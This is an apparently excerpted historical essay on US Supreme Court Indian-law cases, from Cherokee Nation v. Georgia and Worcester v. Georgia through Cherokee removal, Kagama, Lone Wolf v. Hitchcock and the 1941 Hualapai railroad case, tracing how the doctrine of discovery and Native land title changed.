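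Henry Baldwin, whom Jackson had appointed the year before, wrote that there was "no plaintiff in this suit" (p. 31). He considered Indian rights "as sacred as the fee simple" of white owners, but only as rights of occupancy (p. 48). He cited *Johnson v. M'Intosh* for the rule that the government held the soil, jurisdiction and sovereignty, and he rejected some people's view that the discovery rule bound only the European powers among themselves. He argued that because the Cherokees had accepted American protection and let Congress manage their affairs, their treaty might as well have been called "an indenture of servitude" (p. 39). He also feared that if one tribe could sue, "countless tribes" would follow.

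### Thompson's dissent

The dissent was not widely known at first. In April the Cherokee Phoenix reprinted a letter from a correspondent who had thought the decision was unanimous when Marshall delivered it. In July the paper printed Smith Thompson's dissent at length, under the heading *The case of the Cherokee Nation against the State of Georgia*. Joseph Story joined Thompson's dissent, although he had been one of Peck's lawyers in 1810.

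Thompson started from Emer de Vattel, the Swiss authority on the law of nations whom Peck's side had also cited. Vattel held that any nation that governs itself by its own authority and laws is a sovereign state. It remains sovereign even if it makes an unequal alliance, pays tribute, or puts itself under a stronger power's protection, as long as it keeps the right to govern itself (p. 53). Thompson argued that the Cherokees had always kept that right, because the United States had never conquered them and made them its subjects, and every war had ended in a treaty.

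Thompson's argument answers Baldwin, who treated protection as submission, and much of what Johnson wrote. It doesn't refute Marshall, who had agreed that the Cherokees were a state and denied only that they were a foreign one. Thompson recognized this and admitted that the law of nations would do little to clarify the word "foreign", so he needed a second argument.

He based this on jurisdiction. He argued that a country is foreign when it is under a different government, wherever it lies. Canada and Mexico were foreign although they bordered the United States. If Spaniards had occupied the Cherokee country, with a regular government and the same history of treaties, nobody would doubt that they were a foreign nation, even with Georgia on every side of them (pp. 55–56). The treaties were also based on separate jurisdictions. At Hopewell the Cherokees promised to hand over people who committed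 serious crimes against Americans and took refuge in their country, much as Britain and the United States had promised each other in 1794. Georgia would not have needed this promise if its own sheriffs could have made the arrests.

Thompson's weakest evidence was a case in which the Court had treated a bill of exchange, a written order to pay money, as "foreign" because a resident of one American state had drawn it on a resident of another. By that test Virginia is foreign to Maryland, but it is not a "foreign state" under Article III. He did more to weaken Marshall's argument from the commerce clause. The Constitution uses the terms foreign "nations", "states" and "powers" interchangeably, so its drafters were not always careful with labels. They may have named the tribes separately because they were replacing a muddled clause in the Articles of Confederation that had done so.

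Dependence alone does not support Marshall's conclusion. His evidence mixes things the Cherokees had agreed to, such as American protection and control of trade, with things others had decided about them, such as maps and the asserted title. Only the first kind can show that a people has given up part of its independence, and Vattel's protected states had made such concessions without becoming domestic. The Cherokees, however, had conceded more than some of those states. At Holston they promised to make no treaty with any foreign power or individual state, and a people that has no dealings with the rest of the world is hard to call a foreign state. This makes Marshall's reading of the text defensible, though Thompson's was too.

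The purpose of the clause favours Thompson's reading. Letting foreign states sue in a national court gives them a peaceful alternative to reprisals when a state of the Union wrongs them. This applied to the Cherokees, because the treaty of Hopewell required them to demand satisfaction for an injury and give notice before going to war, and their bill listed armed resistance as one of their few remaining choices.

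Thompson would have had the Court protect the Nation's property, but he thought it had to leave the restoration of the Nation's government to the political branches. He wrote that it did not matter for the property claim whether the Cherokees had the fee or "a mere right of occupancy", since they were complaining about interference with their possession (p. 70). The act of 1802 made it a crime to survey land that a treaty secured to an Indian nation, with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to a year in prison. Georgia had just sent out surveyors, and it had also posted armed men at the mines. Thompson denied that Georgia had even "a reversionary interest in the soil" (p. 76). The federal government had promised to extinguish the Indian title for the state's benefit, but the Cherokees had made no such promise, and Georgia had no claim to the land until they agreed to sell. That position is hard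 to reconcile with *Fletcher*, which had allowed Georgia to hold the fee before any such sale.

### A nation that could not sue

Marshall's label gave the Cherokees substantial rights in principle. Four of the six justices agreed that the Cherokees were a self-governing political community that could make treaties. The United States had promised to protect them, and they could keep their land until they chose to cede it. Baldwin would have allowed them occupancy of the land but no sovereignty, and Georgia's judges had allowed them to live by their own customs only as long as the state permitted it.

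As a "domestic dependent nation," the Cherokee Nation had no means of enforcing its rights in the Supreme Court. Marshall wrote more broadly that a tribe could not maintain an action "in the Courts of the United States" (p. 20), though the only question before him was whether it could begin a suit against a state in the Supreme Court. The Cherokees' protection therefore depended on the president, who had already told them that he would not provide it. The National Archives' *Judgment in Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* says the dismissal left them at the mercy of Georgia's laws.

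Some newspapers reported that Georgia had won on the merits. The correspondent in the Phoenix called this a "sheer fabric", and he was right that the Court had approved neither Georgia's conduct nor the president's. Thompson and Story thought some of Georgia's laws were void. Baldwin wrote that the state's jurisdiction was supreme within its borders, but he spoke only for himself. Marshall and McLean gave no opinion on the point.

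Georgia continued to enforce its statutes, including one that required white residents of the Cherokee country to hold a state licence and take an oath. Violators faced at least four years of hard labour. A white missionary convicted under that act could appeal as an ordinary defendant, so the Court's jurisdiction would not depend on whether the Cherokee Nation was a foreign state. In 1832 the Court ruled on Georgia's laws in such a case.

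## Worcester v. Georgia and Cherokee removal

Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, lived at New Echota, the Cherokee capital, where he translated the Bible into Cherokee. In September 1831 a Georgia jury convicted him of living in the Cherokee Nation without a state licence. His appeal gave the Supreme Court the jurisdiction it had lacked in the Nation's own suit, and on 3 March 1832 the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia disregarded the decision and gave the land away by lottery. By the spring of 1839 the United States had moved nearly all the Cherokees to what is now Oklahoma.

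### A prisoner's appeal

The Georgia Guard, which the state had raised to police the gold mines, first arrested Worcester and several other missionaries in March 1831. A Georgia judge released them because he considered them federal employees. Worcester, the local postmaster, soon lost that protection. Blumm (2004), in *Retracing the Discovery Doctrine*, writes that he resigned, while other histories report that the Jackson administration dismissed him so that Georgia could prosecute. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, he then moved to another mission, and the Guard arrested him for the third time when he came home to comfort his wife after their daughter's death.

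The court sentenced eleven men to four years' hard labour. Nine accepted pardons, but Worcester and Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor, refused and went to the penitentiary at Milledgeville. The Cherokee Nation hired William Wirt and other lawyers to represent them.

The Cherokee Nation's 1831 suit had failed because the Nation was not among the plaintiffs who can sue a state in the Supreme Court. Worcester did not have to be one of them, because he was appealing a conviction. Marshall had held in *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821) that the Court could hear such an appeal even though a state was the opposing party. Section 25 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 let the Court review a state's final judgment if the state's judges had ruled against a federal treaty or statute, upheld a state law challenged as contrary to federal law, or denied a right claimed under federal law. Worcester had pleaded that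 Georgia's act violated the Constitution, the act of 1802 and twelve Cherokee treaties. His case came under section 25 because the Georgia judge overruled that plea.

Georgia again sent no lawyer, but this time the clerk of the trial court had forwarded the record. Justice Baldwin dissented, partly because only the clerk had certified the record, although Baldwin had approved the appeal. Justice Johnson was ill. The other five justices, including Thompson and Story, who had dissented in 1831, voted to reverse the conviction.

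### Discovery as a rule among Europeans

Georgia's judges had argued in the Tassel case that whoever owns the soil must also govern the people on it. This probably explains why Marshall went back to land titles in *Worcester v. Georgia*, a case about a prisoner's liberty. He found it "difficult to comprehend" how people in one quarter of the globe could have original claims to the land of people in another (p. 543). He asked whether adventurers who sailed along the coast, and occasionally landed, had acquired the soil from the Atlantic to the Pacific. The Cherokees had asked almost the same question in their bill the year before.

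Marshall then quoted his own sentence from *Johnson* that discovery gave title "against all other European governments", and this time he applied it only to those governments. The rule "shut out the right of competition among those who had agreed to it", but it could not annul the earlier rights of people who had not agreed (p. 544).

Marshall reread the royal charters in the same way. In 1823 he had argued that they must have conveyed the soil because their wording granted it. He now called it an "extravagant and absurd idea" that feeble settlements on the coast had acquired legitimate power to govern the people, or occupy the land, from sea to sea (pp. 544–545). Pennsylvania's charter gave William Penn the power to make war on the "barbarous nations" nearby, which he would not have needed if they were merely his tenants. Marshall inferred that nobody thought those nations were occupying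 Penn's lands "during his pleasure" (p. 545).

| | *Johnson* (1823) | *Worcester* (1832) |
|---|---|---|
| What discovery gave | "Exclusive title", subject to occupancy (p. 574) | "The exclusive right to purchase" (p. 544) |
| What the charters conveyed | The soil, subject to occupancy (pp. 579–580) | The right to buy what Native nations would sell; "blank paper" against the nations themselves (pp. 545–546) |
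| How occupancy could end | Purchase or conquest (p. 587) | Extinguishment by the United States with the nation's consent (p. 560) |
| When a claim became good | When its claimant had asserted and sustained it (p. 591) | When one side had exercised it in practice and the other admitted it (p. 544) |

The last row may show the largest change. Under *Johnson*, a European government could turn its claim into law by maintaining it long enough, whatever the people on the land thought. In *Worcester*, Marshall wrote that claims that had existed "merely in theory" remained dormant, and that both parties understood the other claims and the Native side admitted them.

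Marshall conceded that "power, war, conquest, give rights" which the world accepts after possession (p. 543), so Blumm goes too far in saying that the opinion repudiated what *Johnson* had said about conquest. But Marshall argued that conquest had not happened here. He wrote that the charters authorized war only in defence or for just cause, and that the King had bought land at a price the nations would take but "never coerced a surrender" (p. 547). That is a generous account of a colonial period that included the Pequot War of 1637 and King Philip's War in the 1670s, though colonists fought those wars and Marshall was writing about the Crown.

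Marshall still described Native Americans as "fierce and warlike" (p. 546). In 1823 this had been his reason for denying them the protection usually given to conquered peoples. In 1832 he inferred from it that England, France and Spain had courted them as allies with rich presents and had not provoked them by claiming their land.

### What the Cherokees agreed to at Hopewell

The wording of the treaties was awkward for Worcester's side. In the 1785 Treaty of Hopewell, the United States gave the Cherokees "peace", "allotted" them hunting grounds, and took the power of "managing all their affairs, as they think proper". Johnson and Baldwin had relied on this language in 1831 to argue that the Cherokees were not a sovereign state.

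Marshall examined the wording of the Treaty of Hopewell, in which the United States agreed to "give peace" to the Cherokees. He thought the word "give" meant nothing, because the United States had wanted peace at least as much as the Cherokees did and had sent commissioners to them to get it (p. 551). The chiefs had signed with marks and were settling a boundary, so he thought they could not have been expected to distinguish "allotted" from "marked out" (pp. 552–553). He read "hunting grounds" as a description of the main use of the land at the time, which did not forbid a village or a cornfield.

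Marshall confined the promise about managing "all their affairs" to trade because it came in an article on trade. He reasoned that a broader reading would mean the Cherokees had surrendered control over their future land sales in a phrase slipped into an article about something else, and had unknowingly ended their existence as a nation by making peace (p. 554).

In a separate concurrence, John McLean stated the principle more directly, writing that courts should follow what the words meant to the Native signers and never read doubtful language against them. American courts still use versions of this rule. The rule matters for land because "allotted", as in the northern treaties of 1785–86, implied that the United States had owned the country first. If the Cherokees were ceding one part and keeping another, as Marshall concluded, their right to the part they kept was older than the treaty.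 Marshall's argument is weaker for lacking a Cherokee account of the negotiations. He inferred the chiefs' understanding of the treaty from their illiteracy and from what they had to lose.

Hopewell did not settle matters, and the two sides made a new treaty at Holston in 1791. Marshall noted that it no longer contained the words "allotments" and "hunting grounds", and that the United States now guaranteed all the land the Cherokees had not ceded (pp. 555–556). Both treaties placed the Cherokees under American protection. In 1831 Marshall had cited that protection as one reason they were not a foreign nation, and had compared them to a ward. He now adopted the argument, which Thompson had taken from Vattel in dissent, that a weak state may take a stronger one's protection "without stripping itself of the right of government" (p. 561). In practice, he wrote, protection had meant a promise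 to punish intruders. His 1832 opinion does not contain the words "ward", "pupilage" or "domestic dependent nation".

Marshall concluded that the Cherokee Nation was a distinct community with its own territory, "in which the laws of Georgia can have no force" (p. 561). Georgians could enter only with Cherokee consent or as federal treaties and statutes allowed. The licence law was void because it conflicted with the Constitution, the treaties and the acts of Congress regulating dealings with Indians.

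*Worcester* protected the Cherokees from Georgia much better than from the United States. Marshall wrote that federal powers over war, treaties and Indian commerce covered everything needed to deal with the tribes, and that they were "not limited by any restrictions on their free actions" (p. 559). He was contrasting these powers with those under the muddled Articles of Confederation, when Georgia and North Carolina had claimed a share of control. But the ruling left the Cherokees dependent on a government whose president and Congress had already chosen removal.

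### Was Marshall correcting himself?

Lindsay Robertson, who found the land companies' records, thinks Marshall was trying to undo *Johnson* in *Worcester*. In *The Backstory of Johnson v. M'intosh with Lindsay Robertson*, an episode of the Mapping the Doctrine of Discovery Podcast, he called the two decisions "irreconcilable intentionally" and said Marshall wanted "a do-over". He says Marshall wrote the discovery passages in 1823 mainly to help Virginia's militia veterans, who held disputed land grants in western Kentucky, and gave little thought to the consequences. A few years later, Georgia's governor used the opinion to argue that the state was the Cherokees' landlord. Georgia then abolished the Cherokee government, treating this as a change to the terms of their lease.

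Blumm instead sees *Worcester* as a clarification of *Johnson*. He had already read *Johnson* as giving the government only a right of pre-emption, and he finds the same rule in *Worcester* without the careless language. The Doctrine of Discovery project also finds continuity but judges it much more harshly, arguing that Marshall used ambiguous wording to appear to side with the Cherokees while leaving the premise of *Johnson* in place. A reviewer of Robertson's *Conquest by Law* complained that the book "reads more like an apology for John Marshall".

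Robertson is more convincing about what Marshall wrote. In 1823 Marshall wrote that the government owned the soil, but in 1832 he wrote that it had only an exclusive right to buy it. He began to change his account after Georgia had used *Johnson*, which fits the idea that he regretted the decision.

Robertson is less convincing about Marshall's intentions. He says that *Worcester* does not cite *Johnson*, but Marshall cited it by volume and page when he quoted the discovery rule (p. 544), so he probably did not hope that everyone would forget the case. He quoted the one sentence that suited his new position and left out the passage on the next page about "exclusive title". Robertson also says that nothing in the new version limited Native powers, but Marshall did allow that "irresistible power" had imposed one limit, which barred the nations from dealing with any European power except the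 discoverer (p. 559).

Marshall never said that *Johnson* was wrong, and he may have felt unable to because so many deeds depended on the states' having owned land before they bought out its inhabitants. Since *Worcester* was about a criminal conviction, later judges could treat its account of land title as dicta, and several soon returned to the account in *Johnson*.

### The mandate and the missionaries

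On 5 March the Court sent Georgia a mandate to reverse the conviction and free the prisoners. Later that month it adjourned until January 1833, though it could not have done much more by staying in session. Section 25 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 let the justices order their own judgment carried out only if they had already sent the case back to the state court once, so they had to wait for Georgia to refuse. The Georgia judge refused but put nothing in writing, which left the prisoners' lawyers without a record to bring back to the Court. Federal judges could not free the men by habeas corpus, the order that makes a jailer justify a detention, because the same act limited it to prisoners in federal custody. If the Court had sent a marshal to open the penitentiary, he would have needed soldiers, whom only the president could send.

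Blumm calls the remark attributed to Andrew Jackson, "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it," probably apocryphal. The newspaper editor Horace Greeley printed it in 1864, more than thirty years after the decision, on the recollection of a former congressman. The remark would also have been odd in March 1832, because nobody had yet asked Jackson to enforce anything. But it is consistent with his attitude. He wrote to a friend that April that the decision "has fell still born" and that the Court could not coerce Georgia. In September Marshall told Story that he was slowly coming to believe that "our constitution cannot last".

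The Cherokees' lawyers had hoped Jackson would lose the 1832 election. Wirt ran against him, and Wirt's co-counsel, John Sergeant, was Henry Clay's running mate. Jackson won easily. That November the missionaries authorized their lawyers to ask the Supreme Court for a further order.

South Carolina then gave Jackson a reason to settle the dispute with Georgia. In late November it declared the federal tariff void within its borders, a step known as nullification, and threatened to secede if the government used force. Jackson regarded this as treason. If Worcester's lawyers returned to the Court in January, he would have to either act against Georgia, which might drive it to join South Carolina, or let Georgia defy federal law while he threatened South Carolina for doing the same. His allies pressed Governor Wilson Lumpkin to let the missionaries go, and in December the legislature repealed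 the licence requirement. Worcester and Butler dropped the case on the advice of their missionary board. Lumpkin freed them on 14 January 1833, the day the Court's new term began.

In March Congress passed the Force Act, which authorized Jackson to use troops to collect the tariff. The act also let federal judges free people whom a state had jailed for acts done under federal law, a power that might have helped Worcester a year earlier. In 1992 Georgia pardoned the two men again and called the episode "a stain on the history of criminal justice in Georgia".

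In *The Cherokee Indians and the Supreme Court*, written while he was a justice, Breyer (2002) uses the story to examine the early Court's ability to enforce its judgments. Enforcement was only part of the Cherokees' difficulty. If Georgia had obeyed the mandate immediately, two white men would have left prison, but the Nation was not a party to the case, and nothing in the judgment ordered Georgia to withdraw its surveyors or cancel the lottery. The Cherokees would have needed more cases to protect the land through the courts, and after January 1833 this case was no longer available to them either.

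### The lottery and the Treaty of New Echota

Georgia began drawing lots for the Cherokee country in October 1832, seven months after the decision. It offered about 18,300 farm lots of 160 acres and 35,000 lots of 40 acres in the gold district. The state had let Cherokee households stay on land they had improved, but it narrowed this exception. Under an 1833 act, a Cherokee who hired a white man forfeited his right of occupancy. Joseph Vann, one of the richest men in the Nation, lost his brick mansion and plantation because he had employed a white overseer. In 1835 John Ross, the principal chief, came home from Washington to find a lottery winner living in his house. He moved to a log cabin across the border in Tennessee.

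Jackson's refusal to intervene also divided the Nation's leaders. John Ridge and Elias Boudinot, the editor of the Cherokee Phoenix, had both worked for the lawsuits. In the spring of 1832 Ridge asked Jackson whether he would use federal power to carry out the Court's decision, and Jackson said no. Ridge, his father Major Ridge and Boudinot came to believe that the Cherokees would lose the land regardless of the law and should get the best terms they could. Ross and most of the Nation disagreed.

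In December 1835 a federal commissioner, John Schermerhorn, called the Cherokees to a council at New Echota. Only a few hundred of the more than 16,000 Cherokees in the East came. On 29 December about twenty men signed a treaty ceding all the Nation's land east of the Mississippi. Major Ridge and Boudinot were among them, and John Ridge added his name later in Washington. None of the signers had authority from the Cherokee government.

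The price was $5 million and land in the West. The Nation gave up nearly 8 million acres for a little over 60 cents an acre, about thirty times what the government had usually paid earlier in the century. But the money also had to cover the Cherokees' houses and other improvements, their debts and much of the cost of moving, and the land included farms, mills and gold mines. The higher price still suggests that the right of occupancy was worth something. Jackson's government wanted a signature before it took the land, and it paid far more for one than the United States had paid the Kaskaskias.

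Ross sent protests from the Nation to the Senate, and a later petition had more than 15,000 names. In May 1836 the Senate approved the treaty by 31 votes to 15. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority, so one senator changing sides would have defeated it. The treaty gave the Cherokees two years to leave.

### Removal, 1838–39

About 2,000 Cherokees had left by the deadline. In May 1838 General Winfield Scott arrived with some 7,000 soldiers and militia, who took the remaining Cherokees from their homes, often with only what they could carry, and held them in stockades and camps. The first groups left by river in June, during a drought, and so many people fell ill that Scott agreed to postpone the remaining journeys until autumn and let Ross and the Cherokee council run them. Some 12,000 or more people then travelled west in parties of about a thousand, most of them overland and through the winter,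 and the last arrived in March 1839. Counts of everyone removed usually total about 16,000. The Cherokees took with them many of the roughly 1,600 Black people they held in slavery.

Nobody kept a full record of the dead. Officials and conductors recorded a few hundred deaths on the road. The most widely repeated estimate, about 4,000, goes back to Elizur Butler, Worcester's fellow prisoner, who travelled with the Cherokees as a doctor and included those who died in the camps. In a 1984 article, the demographer Russell Thornton projected how the population would have grown without removal and suggested a toll of about 8,000. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. The lowest leave out the camps and the first year in the West, when disease and hunger killed many more.

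About a thousand Cherokees stayed in North Carolina. Many lived outside the Nation's boundaries, on land that a white merchant, William Holland Thomas, had bought for them and held in his own name. His ordinary deed protected them from removal, which a federal treaty had failed to do for the rest of the Nation. In the West, other Cherokees killed Major Ridge, John Ridge and Boudinot in June 1839 for signing the removal treaty.

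### Southern judges choose *Johnson*

Other southern states wanted the power that Georgia had claimed. Early in 1832, shortly before *Worcester*, Alabama's supreme court decided *Caldwell v. State*, the appeal of a white man convicted of murdering a Creek in Creek country. He argued that the state had no jurisdiction there. The judges relied on *Johnson* to hold that discovery had given the European powers, and after them the states, authority over the land and the people on it. The outcome is hard to fault on the facts, since a ruling for the defendant might have let a murderer go, but the same reasoning let Alabama govern the Creeks themselves.

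In *State v. Foreman* (1835), Tennessee's highest court declined to follow Marshall's 1832 opinion in *Worcester*. The state had charged James Foreman, a Cherokee, with murdering another Cherokee, a supporter of removal, inside the Cherokee Nation. The trial judge followed *Worcester* and ruled that Tennessee could not try him. Chief Justice John Catron, who in 1826 had called Indian title an encumbrance on a white grantee's land, reversed the ruling. He preferred the older account of discovery, which he called "the law of Christendom", and held that discovery carried a right to govern the natives as well as to own the soil. One judge dissented and would have followed *Worcester*.

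A state court has no authority to choose an earlier Supreme Court decision over a later one on the same question. Catron could do so safely because nobody in Washington was going to stop him, and two years later Jackson appointed him to the Supreme Court.

### "As sacred as the fee simple of the whites"

Marshall sat on one more Supreme Court case about Indian title, *Mitchel v. United States* (1835), in the last year of his life. Colin Mitchel and his associates claimed more than a million acres of Florida. Creeks and Seminoles had granted the land to a British trading firm at Pensacola, largely to settle debts, while Florida was still Spanish, and Spanish officials had approved the grants. Most of the price of the 1805 Choctaw cession had gone to the same firm to satisfy its claims. The United States acquired Florida under an 1819 treaty and argued that the buyers had no legal title.

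Baldwin, who had compared a Cherokee treaty to an indenture of servitude, wrote the opinion and ruled for the buyers. He wrote that Native nations had a perpetual right of possession, and that they possessed their hunting grounds as fully as white farmers possessed their cleared fields (p. 746). Courts had settled that their right of occupancy was "as sacred as the fee simple of the whites". He also held that Britain had given up any rights it might have claimed by conquest by making treaties with the southern nations after 1763, and that the United States could not revive those rights.

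Blumm reads this as confirming that a nation could lose its land only by consent or by abandoning it. But Baldwin also wrote that the Crown had held the ultimate fee, subject to the Indians' possession, and could grant it while they still lived there. He was returning to *Johnson*, and according to Robertson he was the first justice to do so. Baldwin's comparison with the fee simple described how firmly courts should protect occupancy but left the fee itself with the government, so later lawyers could quote him on either point.

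Creek and Seminole title mattered in the case because white buyers had acquired it with a European government's approval, not because the case was about protecting a Native nation. The buyers could expect the judgment to be carried out, since Congress had passed a statute sending Florida land claims to the courts and the United States accepted its loss.

The Cherokees had possession, a treaty guarantee and a decision of the same Court in their favour, but in the 1830s the only official with the power to carry out the guarantee was a president who wanted them to leave. Nine months after Baldwin called occupancy sacred, Jackson's commissioner was at New Echota collecting signatures for a removal treaty. Later generations benefited from *Worcester*, which lawyers used to keep state law out of Native territory until the Court began to retreat from it.

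## From wardship to taking without compensation, 1842–1955

Ten years after *Worcester*, in *Martin v. Waddell* (1842), the Supreme Court returned to the broad account of discovery that Marshall had given in 1823. Waddell claimed a hundred acres of the bottom of Raritan Bay, New Jersey, under a title from the colony's proprietors, while Martin was taking oysters there under a state law. Roger Taney, Marshall's successor as chief justice, traced both claims back to a grant by Charles II. He wrote that England had claimed its American possessions by discovery, not conquest, and that Europeans regarded the tribes as "mere temporary occupants of the soil" (p. 409).

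No Native nation had an interest in the oysters, and both sides relied on the same royal grant, so the passage was dicta. But the word "temporary" was new. In 1831 Marshall had treated the Cherokees' right as lasting until they chose to give it up.

Taney went further in *United States v. Rogers* (1846). William Rogers, a white man whom the Cherokees had adopted in the West, was accused of killing another white man there. Federal law left crimes between Indians to the nation concerned, and Taney held that adoption did not make Rogers an Indian for that purpose. Although the ruling did not require it, he added that Europeans had never regarded the tribes as owners of their territories. He wrote that the Cherokees lived on land the United States had "assigned to them" and that they "hold with the assent of the United States". In fact, they had given up their eastern country for that land, and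 in 1838 the president had signed a patent granting it to them in fee simple, to revert to the United States only if the Nation died out or abandoned it. Nobody was there to correct Taney, because Rogers had died before the Court heard the case and no lawyer argued his side.

Taney's Court sometimes protected occupancy. In *Fellows v. Blacksmith* (1857), it upheld damages for a Seneca whom a land company's agents had thrown out of his sawmill, ruling that only the federal government could carry out a removal treaty. The next day, in *Dred Scott*, Taney wrote that the Indians had been free to occupy their land for as long as they thought proper. This more generous history suited his argument, which contrasted Indians with Black Americans, to whom he was denying citizenship.

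### *United States v. Kagama*

Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for agreements that only the Senate had approved. The statute left existing treaties in force, but from then on Congress could govern Native nations by ordinary legislation, on which they had no vote.

In 1883 the Supreme Court freed Crow Dog, a Lakota whom a federal court had sentenced to death for killing the leader Spotted Tail. The Court ruled that Congress had not clearly given federal courts power over crimes between members of the same nation. Congress responded in March 1885 by making seven serious crimes on reservations federal offences. Prosecutors soon charged Kagama with murdering another Indian on the Hoopa Valley Reservation in California.

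The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, so its lawyers had to find one that covered this law. They relied on the power to regulate commerce with the Indian tribes. Justice Samuel Miller, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Kagama* (1886), thought it "a very strained construction" to treat a murder law as a regulation of commerce (p. 378), but he upheld the statute on other grounds.

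He reasoned first that either the federal government or a state controlled the soil and people of the United States, and that no third sovereign existed (p. 379). The Hoopa Valley was American soil, bought from Mexico. He then drew on Marshall's comparison of the Cherokees to a ward, writing that the tribes "are the wards of the nation", dependent on it for food and political rights. He admitted that their weakness was largely the result of how the government had dealt with them, and argued that this weakness gave rise to "the duty of protection, and with it the power" (pp. 383–384).

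Miller turned wardship, which Marshall had offered only as a comparison, into a source of legislative power. Deriving power from a duty to protect is plausible up to a point, since someone who must protect a child needs some authority over the child. But a guardian's duty also limits what he may do, and Miller described no limit and no court that could impose one. On his reasoning, the government's claim to govern a nation grew stronger the more it weakened that nation.

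Miller also misreported the cases he cited. He wrote that the Court had held in 1831 that tribes were neither states nor nations (p. 382), although Marshall had accepted that the Cherokees were a state and denied only that they were a foreign one. He described *Worcester* as a case about Cherokees who had sold their land and failed to leave (p. 384), but the Treaty of New Echota, in which the land was ceded, came nearly four years after the decision.

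The result could be defended on practical grounds. Miller called the people of the neighbouring states the tribes' "deadliest enemies", which was a fair description of northern California, where settlers had massacred Native people in the 1850s and 1860s. Federal power kept state sheriffs out, as it had in *Worcester*. But the people of the Hoopa Valley had not asked for the new law, and Miller's argument was not limited to crime.

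### Allotment and *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*

In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, also called the Dawes Act after its Senate sponsor. It let the president divide a reservation into private farms, usually 160 acres for the head of a family, 80 for a single adult and 40 for a child. The government would hold each farm in trust for twenty-five years, during which the owner could not sell it and the state could not tax it. The owner would then receive fee simple title. The government could buy the remaining "surplus" land and open it to settlers. Reformers believed that private farms would turn Native people into American citizens, and western politicians saw that allotment would leave a large surplus.

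Under the act, the government had to negotiate with the tribe for the surplus land. The Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches of south-western Oklahoma had stronger protection, because Article 12 of their 1867 Medicine Lodge Creek treaty required three-fourths of the adult men to sign any cession of their reservation. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for an agreement under which each member would keep 160 acres and the United States would pay $2 million for most of the rest, a little over two million acres. Many signers soon said that the interpreters had misled them, and the Secretary of the Interior later told the Senate that the signatures fell short of three-fourths. Congress enacted a revised version anyway in June 1900, without returning it to the three nations for approval.

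Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the sale. While his case was on its way to the Supreme Court, the government opened the land in August 1901 and distributed it by lottery, as Georgia had distributed the Cherokee country.

In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), Justice Edward White did not decide whether the signatures were genuine or sufficient. He wrote that Congress had exercised "plenary authority", meaning full authority, over tribal relations from the beginning, and that this power was political and outside the control of the courts (p. 565). Lawyers have called it plenary power ever since. Congress could therefore override an Indian treaty, though White presumed that it would do so only for good reasons. He also presumed that Congress had acted in "perfect good faith" in this case, and he described the sale as a mere change in the form of investment of tribal property, from land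 to money (p. 568).

Part of this was ordinary law, since an American court will apply a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty, even a treaty with France. But the Kiowas, unlike France, had no means of retaliation. Their treaty also secured land they already lived on, and Congress's power to break a promise to France does not let it seize a Frenchman's house in Ohio without paying. White's comparison with an investment does not answer the Kiowas' objection either, because if a trustee sells a family's farm against its wishes and at a price he chose himself, a court will ordinarily ask what the farm was worth.

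White's history was also wrong. For most of the period since 1790, the government had obtained land by agreement, at least on paper, and Marshall had written in 1832 that extinguishment required the nation's consent. Blumm, in *Retracing the Discovery Doctrine*, therefore holds the Court and the generation that produced *Lone Wolf* responsible for it, rather than Marshall's. He is right about the treaty. But Marshall had also written that federal powers over the tribes were free of restrictions, and he had left their enforcement to the political branches, so White's position had some basis in Marshall's opinions.

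In 1904, knowing that the decision allowed it, Congress opened part of the Rosebud Reservation in South Dakota without the consent that the Lakotas' 1868 treaty required.

According to the usual figures, Native nations and their members held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Roughly 60 million of the 90 million acres lost were surplus land, and most of the rest were farms that allottees or their heirs sold or lost. The total, nearly two-thirds of the 1887 holdings, includes land lost under separate statutes and agreements, so the 1887 act was not the only cause.

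Fee title caused much of the land loss among individual owners. Once the trust ended, an allottee could sell to anyone, mortgage the farm, or lose it to the county for unpaid taxes. From 1906 officials could end the trust early if they judged him competent. Many owners had little cash and could borrow only against the land. An allottee with fee title had many possible buyers, unlike earlier Native sellers, but neighbours and local officials knew that he was often selling to pay a debt.

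### The Hualapais and the railroad

In the 1930s the Court began to require the federal government to pay for tribal land it took. The United States had settled the Northern Arapahoes on a Wyoming reservation that an 1868 treaty had set apart for the Shoshones alone. In *Shoshone Tribe v. United States* (1937), Justice Benjamin Cardozo accepted that the government could manage the tribe's property but wrote that "spoliation is not management". A second decision the next year confirmed that the payment must cover the timber and minerals. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the treaty gave the Shoshones' land that protection. Lawyers call land rights that Congress has confirmed by treaty or statute "recognized title".

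The Hualapais of north-western Arizona had no such treaty. In 1866 Congress granted a railroad company alternate square miles along its planned route, and promised to extinguish the Indian title to the granted land only by "voluntary cession". The company's successor later claimed full ownership of the land, both inside and outside the Hualapai reservation. The United States sued on the Hualapais' behalf, with Felix Cohen among the lawyers on its brief. The railroad argued that occupancy had no legal force unless a treaty or statute had confirmed it. Arizona supported the railroad, and its attorney general warned that a contrary ruling would cast doubt on the title to most of the state.

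Writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *United States v. Santa Fe Pacific Railroad Co.* (1941), Justice William Douglas rejected the railroad's argument. He held that Indian title depends on a question of fact, whether the nation had exclusively occupied a definable territory as its ancestral home (p. 345). If it had, the railroad took the fee subject to the nation's occupancy. Marshall had compared Indian occupancy to a lease that could defeat an ejectment in his 1823 opinion, and Douglas gave that comparison practical effect against a powerful corporation.

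Douglas also examined the government's claim that it had ended the Hualapais' right. In 1865 Congress had set apart 75,000 acres on the Colorado River for several nations. Charles Poston, Arizona's delegate in Congress, explained that he had proposed they give up 120,000 square miles in return, so they would have kept about one acre in a thousand. Poston thought the theory that they had no land to sell was a "fiction of law" that they could not be expected to follow. The Hualapais did not accept the offer. In 1874 officials forced them onto the river reservation, where many fell ill in the heat, and the next year they left together. Douglas called the removal "high-handed" and held that it did not end their right, because Congress had not ordered it (p. 355). Congress had to make its intention to end the right plain, and a court should not readily infer it.

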